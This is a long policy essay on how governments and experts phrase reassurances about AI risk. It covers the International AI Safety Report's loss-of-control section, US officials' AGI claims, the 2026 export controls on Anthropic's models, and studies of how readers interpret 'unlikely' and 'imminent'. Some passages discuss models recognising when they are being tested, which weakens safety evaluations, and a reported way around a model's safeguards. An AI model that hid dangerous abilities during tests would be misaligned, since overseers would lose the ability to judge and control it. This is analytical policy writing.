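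The International AI Safety Report's own figures suggest that such remarks go out of date quickly. In 2026, the report said that the length of task AI agents can complete had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it more than triples in a year. The October update implies faster recent growth. Within about a year, the tasks AI could complete half the time went from ones that take a person 18 minutes to ones that take over two hours.

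A rough calculation shows how "not yet feasible" might be given a date. Suppose that loss of control would require an AI system to carry out a project that takes a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Getting there from two hours in October 2025 would take a little over six doublings. If each takes seven months, AI reaches that level in mid-2029. At the previous year's faster pace of one doubling about every four and a half months, it does so in early 2028. This isn't a forecast, because nobody knows how long a project would have to be, and a system that fails half the time would probably get caught. But it would have given governments a date to recheck the reassurance.

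### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report's main advice about timing is its account of the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early on thin evidence and waiting too long. In January 2025, Bengio warned that waiting might even make the risk impossible to reduce if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues warned that waiting could leave society vulnerable to serious harm, but they no longer warned that it could make a remedy impossible. That possibility distinguishes loss of control from most policy problems. A government that is late to regulate a polluting factory can usually still do so, whereas a government that has lost control of an AI system may be unable to regain it.

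Bengio mentioned two ways to reduce the dilemma: agreeing in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, and requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. These differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. The developer can release it under an advance agreement, because no evidence has triggered the measures, but has to wait if evidence of safety is required first. The choice between them may therefore matter more than any forecast, because it determines who bears the consequences of not knowing.

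Both approaches depend on tests, which are less informative when models recognise them. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of having a dangerous ability, and tests would detect that ability nine times in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1 percent. If the model can often recognise that it is being tested, and the tests would detect the ability only half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 5 percent. In general, the chance of danger after a pass is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), where p is the chance before the test and d is the chance that the test detects the ability if the model has it. As d approaches zero, the result approaches p, so a pass gives the developer almost no new information.

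The case for waiting is weaker for loss of control than for most risks, because the same progress that makes AI more dangerous may also make the danger harder to detect. People who want to wait usually assume that the evidence will improve with time, as it does for most risks. Researchers are working on better tests that could reverse this, but in early results the tests have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

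The International AI Safety Report became slightly firmer about preparation. In May 2024 it said it was unclear whether the necessary technical progress would take many years. From January 2025 it said that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation. Waiting until the danger was clear might not leave enough time, it added, at least if progress was extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hid their faults. It also told policymakers that preparation has costs and that the danger may never arrive.

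### Too soft or too speculative

A document that has to satisfy experts from 30 countries may understate the danger. Companies including Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also commented on drafts of both full editions. The "likely" group and the horizon both disappeared, as one would expect if the writers cut whatever some reviewer found too strong in each round of comments. But there is no direct evidence that this happened, and the panel could not veto the text. The writers also strengthened the wording in places, most clearly when they dropped "negligible".

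A bigger problem is that the list of opinions doesn't indicate how many experts hold each one, so a reader can't tell whether 2 percent or 40 percent think loss of control is likely. Katja Grace's surveys had already shown that researchers will put rough numbers on extreme outcomes. In the interim version, Bengio warned that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. That is a good reason to treat a survey cautiously, but a list without numbers also relies on their opinions and is less informative.

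The opposite criticism is that loss of control gets too much attention for something that has never happened. The House of Lords committee made a similar complaint about British policy in February 2024. Bengio recorded that some researchers saw little progress towards the kinds of AI that others feared. In 2026, sceptics argued either that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Evidence that models can recognise tests counts against the second argument but does little to refute the first.

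The amount of space gives this criticism some support. The International AI Safety Report covered loss of control as one of 13 risks with their own sections in January 2025 and one of eight in February 2026, because it dropped subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The section on loss of control shrank from about ten pages to eight. The 2026 report says it narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, where uncertainty is greatest and careful analysis is most useful. That is sensible, provided that ministers also read about the harms that others now cover. A minister who reads only this report may think that discrimination by AI systems matters less than it did.

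### How governments used the editions

Each main edition was timed for a summit: the interim version for Seoul in May 2024, the first full edition for Paris in February 2025 and the second for Delhi in February 2026. Ministers from the host countries and Britain wrote forewords, which suggest what they wanted readers to notice. In 2024 Lee Jong-Ho, South Korea's science minister, mentioned the possibility of "autonomous systems exceeding human control". No minister mentioned it in the 2025 or 2026 forewords, although the evidence had grown. The British and French ministers wrote in 2025 about growing their economies and modernising public services, and argued that people would not adopt AI unless it was safe.

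India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, came closest to using the report's content in 2026. He singled out "if-then" commitments, in which a developer says in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, and called the world's frameworks for managing risk immature. At the Delhi summit he was also collecting endorsements for a declaration on AI, which he hoped more than 80 countries would support, according to Common Dreams.

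The United States nominated a panel member for the report's first two editions but declined to back the third, which left 29 countries on the panel. Its absence matters more than the loss of one country usually would, because so many of the companies that build the most advanced models are American.

It is harder to show that any edition influenced a law. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues listed new rules and guidance for general-purpose AI, including the European Union's code of practice, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and South Korea's Basic Act on AI, but did not claim to have inspired any of them. The European code covers loss of control, so the experts' continued reassurance that current systems could not pose this danger did not stop Europe from asking companies to address it.

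Since 2026 governments have had a second source of joint scientific advice, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres said that policy "cannot be built on guesswork", hype or disinformation. The panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings, so it reached many governments that have no member on Bengio's panel. The International AI Safety Report had already narrowed its scope, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work on the wider effects of AI. It leaves policy to governments, whereas the UN panel has called for a global framework for governing AI, with shared standards and monitoring, as Common Dreams reported.

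## US officials on "imminent" AGI in 2025 and the controls of 2026

The United States declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Six months before it appeared, White House officials David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser on AI, had told the public that fears of rapid progress towards AGI were mistaken. Ten months after they spoke, the same administration forced an American company to withdraw its two most advanced models.

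### The reaction to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, disappointing many people who had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Sacks responded on X that Saturday, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full. He meant the prediction of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence.

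Sacks pointed out that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and that companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought could not happen once one of them had achieved take-off. Models were also developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics. People still had to give them goals and context and check the output, so he considered predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

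This is good evidence that no take-off had begun by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether one would begin later. People who expect a take-off usually think it will start when AI can do most AI research by itself. Before then, companies with similar methods and chips should stay close together, so the clustering fits both their view and Sacks's. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Much of his post is therefore limited to the present, although the sentence about doomers is not.

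Krishnan made the stronger claim about timing, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If "imminent" meant within a year, he was right that AGI wasn't imminent, because it has still not arrived by any definition as demanding as the White House's of 2016. But one disappointing launch could not have proved that. Someone who had put the chance of AGI within three years at 20 percent, and thought a launch like GPT-5's was twice as likely if AGI was more than three years away, should have lowered the estimate to about 11 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, they would have to think such a launch was about 25 times as likely in that case.

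The launch was also an odd measure of progress, because OpenAI chose which model to call GPT-5. It had released o3, a major advance on GPT-4, four months earlier, and it had an unreleased reasoning model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* noted that GPT-5 was exactly on the exponential trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and warned that people like Sacks might get "a false sense of security". It acknowledged that this measure might overstate models' practical usefulness, since agents often wrote code that worked but was unusable without further changes.

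### The policy behind the reassurance

Officials who rejected talk of imminent AGI had not rejected testing. The administration had published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, before GPT-5 appeared. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) lists the plan among the documents that reflect the administration's deregulatory, "innovation first" approach, but the plan also provided for the government to test frontier models (the most advanced ones) for national security risks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for this testing and tests models before release if their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI had made models available to it since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank.

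The Trump administration was much less willing to let states write their own AI rules. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order telling White House advisers to work with Congress on a single federal framework that would override state AI laws. Opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, had delayed an earlier draft, and the final version limited what the legislation should override, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The order also required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* predicted that the most comprehensive laws, those of Colorado and California, would be the most likely targets.

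This policy is indirectly connected to the claims about AGI. The administration mainly argued that excessive rules would slow innovation, which someone could believe while expecting AGI within two years. But the reassurance weakened an obvious objection to the policy, that states should be free to act on severe risks while Congress had not. If those risks were overhyped, there was less to lose by stopping the states before a federal law existed.

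### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, gave the administration a more immediate problem. Officials drafted an order on government access to such models, but Trump pulled it on 21 May. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease et al., 2026) reports that technology leaders had already gathered at the White House for the signing. According to Arnold & Porter, the draft would reportedly have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days, and Trump reportedly feared that it would hold American companies back in competition with China.

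On 2 June he signed a revised version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public might wait longer.

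Trump also reassured the industry that nothing in that section of the order authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Analysts disagreed about how much had changed. Arnold & Porter called the order a "notable departure" for a deregulatory administration. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that the administration still had little appetite for regulation and had acted because it needed to be seen doing something. Both descriptions were reasonable at the time, since the order did not require developers to do anything but made an intelligence agency responsible for judging how dangerous commercial models were.

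### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a closely related version with safeguards for general use. The company now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement ten days earlier. The Commerce Department imposed this one under a different law, and only on Anthropic.

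*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and gives both sides' accounts. Sacks, by then no longer White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon operable, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

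Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known flaws. The company said it had seen only a demonstration that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the faults in it. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any such technique.

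Anthropic's defence relied on much the same point as Sacks had made in August 2025, that the leading models were close in ability. If so, withdrawing one company's model would do little for security. The models may not have been quite equal, since Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview ahead of the trend in hacking skill. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which is hard to justify if those abilities were the danger.

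Some people therefore suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations reported another explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Outsiders could not confirm either explanation because the government had not published the letter.

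The legal basis was also disputed. Rozenshtein thought it plausible on its face, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treated it as strained. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a model, to the list of controlled goods. Trump's officials had rescinded that rule in May 2025, so they had to improvise a year later.

In late June the government let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate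 with the authorities.

### GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under controls. At the government's request, OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of partners. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration would approve customers case by case, and that the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office. OpenAI cooperated but said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from others. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

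In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it. Officials wrote that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework therefore does not restrict models such as Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A year earlier, Sacks had praised open models for offering 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, an advantage that attackers can also use.

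In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or who has seen it. He had made the same case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, where he argued that OpenAI's consent meant little after what had happened to Anthropic. The Center opposes the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the technology industry, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

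In the administration's defense, Trump disclaimed licensing only under one section of the order, and the Commerce Department used separate powers. But a company planning a release cares less about this legal distinction than about whether the government can stop the release, and after June every American developer knew that the government could.

### Whether events overtook the reassurance

One reading of this history is that events proved the officials wrong. They had told people to stop worrying about rapid progress, and within a year progress was rapid enough that a deregulatory government began controlling individual releases. Another reading is that the events of 2026 did not test Sacks and Krishnan's claims, because they were talking about AGI and the controls were a response to hacking.

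The wording of the official documents favours the second reading. Trump did not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control in the June order, and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Sacks spoke of a cyber weapon and Lutnick of diversion. A model that excelled only at hacking could have prompted each of these steps, so none of them shows that AGI was imminent in August 2025.

As advice, though, the reassurance had aged badly by June. Sacks wrote about current models as well as AGI, saying that the latest ones were not "the stuff of apocalyptic pronouncements" and that "Oppenheimer has left the building". A member of Congress could reasonably have concluded that no model would soon need restraining. But a model can become dangerous enough to need controls long before it matches people at everything. The 2016 White House committee had told officials to give superintelligence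 little weight in current policy, but it had at least looked for measures that would make sense whether or not the fears were justified. A clear legal process for holding back a dangerous model would be such a measure.

Sacks's main argument also applies to some dangers but not others. Competition among five American companies makes it less likely that one of them will dominate the world through AI, but it does not make misuse less likely, because an attacker needs only one model with weak safeguards. Hacking tools are therefore hard to contain partly because of the decentralisation that Sacks welcomed. If each of five equally capable models had an independent 10 percent chance of a serious failure in its safeguards, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

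The government's preparations were incomplete when it needed them. Agencies had 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework, but the Commerce Department acted on the tenth day. It would be unfair to blame this mainly on two posts about GPT-5, because the Action Plan had provided for testing and government experts had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release. The government still had no agreed rule for responding to a bad test result. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write one, and Anthropic said it supported a power to block unsafe releases if the process was transparent and set out in law.

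### What officials have said since

Sacks has not softened his view. In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for regulation, he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

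His position that developers are responsible for safety is consistent with his accusation in June that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. But that month he also defended the government for overruling a developer that believed its model was safe enough. If developers are responsible until the government disagrees, they need to know in advance what it will object to.

No official seems to have withdrawn the statements of August 2025 or said publicly that the administration had changed its mind about the pace of AI. Trump came closest in the June order, where he wrote that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations", though the order begins by praising his administration for refusing to stifle innovation. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents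 the measures as support for American innovation and cyber defence. That month Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House still opposed regulation in principle while intervening company by company. The NSA's benchmark for how skilled at hacking a model must be to become "covered" would be the clearest sign of what officials now consider dangerous, but it is classified.

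## How people understand "imminent", "foreseeable" and "unlikely"

Readers of a time-hedged reassurance have to work out how small a chance an official means by "unlikely", and how long a period by "imminent" or "foreseeable". Psychologists have tested how people read probability words, mostly with sentences about climate change. Similar experiments on time words seem to be rare, although lawyers have long argued about "imminent" and "foreseeable".

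### The "serious possibility" of 1951

In March 1951 American intelligence officials concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that this jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 80 percent.

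The estimate named an event and an end date, so only the probability was vague. Because the board members had agreed on a phrase, they didn't notice that they disagreed about the odds. This can happen whenever a panel negotiates its wording, and it may have happened with the phrase "modest-likelihood", applied to the risk of loss of control in the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

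Kent drew up a table assigning percentages to five terms, much as the British probability yardstick does now. He wanted readers to understand that analysts who called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down an American spy plane by November 1965 meant there was about a 25 percent chance he would. He also proposed never putting an adjective before "possibility", which would have ruled out both "serious possibility" and the yardstick's "realistic possibility".

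Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought such precision was bogus. Kent admitted they had one strong argument, which was that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer tries to convey it.

A survey published by the CIA found, however, that policy officials and intelligence analysts understand some hedges similarly. For "unlikely", both groups most often answered 20 percent, and about four in five agreed to within ten points. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60 percent among analysts and 70 percent among policy officials, and only about half of each group agreed to within ten points.

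### The climate panel's phrases

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, assigns each of its probability phrases an official percentage range. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the phrases as the IPCC intended. They recruited 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60 percent of them students. Participants read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and, for each, gave the probability they thought the authors had in mind and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

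One group saw only the sentences. A second could click a button to open the official table of percentages. Two more groups saw a range of percentages beside every phrase, either the official range or a narrower one within it. The table below combines the first two groups into one and the last two into another.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers |
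|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |

When the sentence gave no numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". The official table helped only slightly when people had to open it themselves. Putting numbers in the sentence helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 percent to 41 percent.

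These readers overestimated small risks. If people read official statements about AI the same way, calling a danger "very unlikely" will reassure them less than the author intended. The White House's 2016 covering letter called general AI within 20 years "very unlikely".

The experiment may exaggerate the problem. Budescu and colleagues had to alter some sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely", and three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives, such as the statement that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Participants may have lost track of what was unlikely. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

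They repeated the test on a much larger scale for a study published in 2014, with 25 samples from 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences, either with the official table or with the numbers beside each phrase. In every sample, people placed the phrases closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Numbers beside the phrase raised the share of correct readings from 16 percent to 32 percent for "very unlikely", and from 27 percent to 40 percent on average.

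The instructions asked what the authors meant, but some people may have let their own opinion of the event influence their answers, Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net. He suggested this as one reason so many people got it wrong with the answer in front of them. The same could easily happen with AI, where someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible may read different odds into "unlikely" than someone who expects it by 2030.

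Another approach is to change the official ranges to fit the way people already use the words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) derived new ranges from American participants' answers and checked them against answers from Australian and British participants. About 40 percent of readings matched the new ranges, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. Part of this gain came from widening the IPCC's narrow ranges for extreme phrases, since a wider range is easier to match. A wider range for "very unlikely" also gives a minister less information.

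Some later readers did much better. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, gave IPCC sentences to 196 American online workers and 198 British students, all of whom could open the official table. Among those who saw the IPCC's own phrases, 82 percent of the Americans' readings of "unlikely" fell within the official range, compared with 67 percent of the students'. For "very unlikely", the figures were 65 and 44 percent. How badly people misread these phrases therefore depends a good deal on who they are and which sentences they see.

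### The same odds, a different decision

Even when readers get the number right, "unlikely" can affect what they do. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared the word with phrases such as "there is a small possibility" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean 24 percent on average and "a small possibility" to mean 19 percent. When they then had to choose a reason to complete a flood forecast, 97 percent of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20 percent of those who saw "a small possibility". "Unlikely" also made a scientist seem to disagree more with other scientists.

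In an experiment in the 2020 paper, 55 people played a landslide expert and each decided 48 times whether to evacuate an area after reading a forecast. They earned 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost 5 for a needless one. Staying lost them 50 points if a landslide came and nothing if it did not. Evacuating therefore scored better on average whenever the chance of a landslide was above 1/15, or about 7 percent. A "very unlikely" landslide had a 10 percent chance of happening in the game, so players should have evacuated.

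In a landslide game, players failed to evacuate before a landslide in 11 percent of decisions when forecasts used the IPCC's phrases, such as "unlikely", and in 6 percent when they used phrases such as "a small probability", although players had judged the two sets of phrases to convey similar odds. The second set also led to more needless evacuations, 31 percent against 17 percent, and more wrong decisions overall. Players still scored more points with it, because the penalty for a missed landslide was ten times the penalty for a false alarm.

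Neither wording is neutral, and which one serves people better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about that. The effect on feelings was weaker than the effect on attention. In another of the 2025 experiments, 802 people read projections of extreme warming, and their level of concern did not differ between "unlikely", "a small probability" and "10–33%".

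These results bear on the National Cyber Security Centre's judgement that fully automated advanced cyberattacks were "unlikely" by 2027, since a 25 to 35 percent chance is high for an event that could do a lot of damage. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich likewise said that communities could not afford to ignore a 20 percent chance of extreme sea-level rise, but that calling it "unlikely" might make people less willing to prepare.

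### How long "imminent" and "foreseeable" last

Participants in these experiments judged probabilities and were not asked how many years "soon" or "imminent" covers. It would be surprising if people agreed more closely about time words, which have no official table defining them. When a sentence contains both a probability word and a time word, the confusion compounds.

Some people take "unlikely" to mean 5 percent and others 50 percent, according to Juanchich and colleagues. If officials write that a disaster is "unlikely in the near future", one reader might think of a 5 percent chance over ten years and another of a 50 percent chance over two. If the risk is the same every year, a chance p over n years implies a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n), so the first reader expects a yearly risk of about 0.5 percent and the second about 29 percent, more than 50 times as high.

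Under American wildlife law, the "foreseeable" future can extend many decades. The Endangered Species Act protects a species as "threatened" if it is likely to become endangered "within the foreseeable future", a phrase Congress did not define. Officials decide case by case, according to how far ahead they can make reliable predictions. When the Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear in 2008, it used 45 years. Four years later, the National Marine Fisheries Service relied on climate projections to the end of the century to list a population of bearded seals. Federal appeals courts upheld both decisions.

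Etzioni's "foreseeable horizon" for superintelligence was 25 years, which is well within what wildlife officials consider the foreseeable future for polar bears. But their test depends on how reliable the predictions are, and predictions about AI are much less reliable than those about sea ice. By that standard, a promise that AI poses no danger "in the foreseeable future" might cover less than five years, since few people foresaw even the past five. A reader would probably assume instead that the experts can see a long way ahead and have found no danger.

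The meaning of "imminent" has varied just as much in the law of self-defence. In 1989 the Supreme Court of North Carolina held that Judy Norman, who had shot her violent husband while he slept, had not faced an imminent threat. The court reasoned that an imminent danger is one that a person must meet instantly. On that reading, the word covers minutes at most. International lawyers often start from an equally strict formula of 1841, in which the American secretary of state Daniel Webster required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left "no moment for deliberation".

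The US Justice Department took a much broader view of "imminent" in a 2011 white paper on killing leaders of al-Qaeda abroad. It argued that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence that a specific attack would happen in the immediate future. One consideration was whether the government would have another chance to act. Civil liberties lawyers objected that this deprived the word of its ordinary meaning, and there is good reason to define it narrowly when it is used to authorize a killing.

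The Justice Department's reading would be useful in statements about AI in one respect. It links imminence to the last chance to act, which is close to the idea of lead time. On this reading, a danger 15 years away would already be imminent if preparing for it took 15 years.

### British beef

British officials faced a similar problem with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in the 1980s and 1990s. They thought the risk to people was remote but took precautions in case they were wrong, including a ban on using the parts of cattle most likely to carry infection. They also repeatedly told the public that beef was safe to eat.

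The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) found that some of those statements failed to explain that beef was safe only if everyone followed the precautions. The public therefore took them to mean that BSE could not pass to humans at all. Sir Donald Acheson, the chief medical officer, was among those at fault. In a passage quoted by The Telegraph, the inquiry found that he considered beef safe only because potentially infective parts were being removed, but had not explained this.

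On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. The BSE Inquiry later found that the earlier impression of no risk had contributed significantly to the public's "feeling of betrayal". It reported that more than 80 people, most of them young, had by then died or were thought to be dying.

The government had not deliberately lied about BSE or hidden the growing scientific knowledge about it. But as that knowledge cast doubt on the early theory that BSE would behave like scrapie, an older sheep disease, nobody told the public that the risk to humans now looked more likely. The inquiry thought officials had held back because they feared an excessive reaction. The Independent quotes the inquiry as saying that officials, who believed the risk was remote, "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude". The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad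 Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reports that the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake.

BSE is an imperfect precedent for AI. The officials left out the condition, so the case is poor evidence that people ignore a qualification when they hear it. There would also have been no such inquiry if BSE had turned out to be harmless to humans, and there may be many cases in which officials dropped a qualification, the danger never arrived and nobody felt betrayed. The inquiry based its view of public feeling on judgement rather than experiment.

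The finding that officials failed to update the public is the most relevant to AI, because the White House has not publicly corrected its 2016 or 2025 reassurances either. If AGI arrives soon, people may remember those reassurances as the last thing they heard.

### Whether distant dangers distract from present ones

Some critics want officials to say less about distant dangers because they think it distracts from harms AI is already causing. A 2023 Nature editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The House of Lords committee gave ministers the same warning a few months later.

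Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

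Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers care much less about present harms.

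Hoes and Gilardi's findings are weaker evidence about governments than about individuals. A person can worry about two risks at once, but a ministry that moves ten officials from online fraud to loss of control has ten fewer people working on fraud. The Lords committee was complaining about that kind of choice, which a survey of newspaper readers can't settle. Hoes and Gilardi also studied warnings rather than reassurances, so they did not test whether reading that a danger is "not imminent" makes people less willing to prepare for it.

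Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) have a different worry. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, talk of distant danger is too weak to distract anyone for long. Most of them work for campaigning or advocacy organisations, which gives them a reason to test messages carefully but also an interest in finding one they can use.

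### What nobody has tested on legislators

None of these experiments specifically recruited legislators. Budescu's first participants were mostly students, Juanchich's landslide experts came from a university's pool of volunteers, and Hoes and Gilardi used an online panel. Kent's account and the CIA survey come closest, but they concern officials whose job is to read intelligence.

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, considered the evidence from the public irrelevant. He told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the phrases at the report's launch and that none had raised a serious objection. But the lack of objections doesn't show that they all understood the phrases the same way. Kent's board had not objected to "serious possibility" either, and its members' interpretations of it differed by as much as 60 percentage points.

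Legislators might read hedges better than the public does, because they have staff and can question witnesses about what a phrase means. They might also read them worse, since a member who already opposes a bill has a reason to quote "not imminent" and leave out whatever came with it. A speaker can also drop the time period from a statement without ill will, as Lord Knight did in a 2024 speech, though one speech can't show how often this happens.

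Researchers could test how legislators and their staff understand "not imminent" with a fairly inexpensive experiment. They could give some participants a briefing that calls a danger "not imminent", give others the same briefing with a probability and a date instead, and ask both groups when work on the problem should begin.

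## Better ways to state when a risk might arrive

A probability and a date would remove most of the vagueness from "not imminent". A minister would also need to know how long preparation takes, to decide when to start, and how to tell when the judgement has gone out of date. A useful statement about a future danger has eight elements.

| Element | What the authors should state |
|---|---|
| Event | What would have to happen, precisely enough for opponents to agree on whether it had |
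| End date | The last day the statement covers, preferably with at least one later date as well |
| Probability | A number or range for each date |
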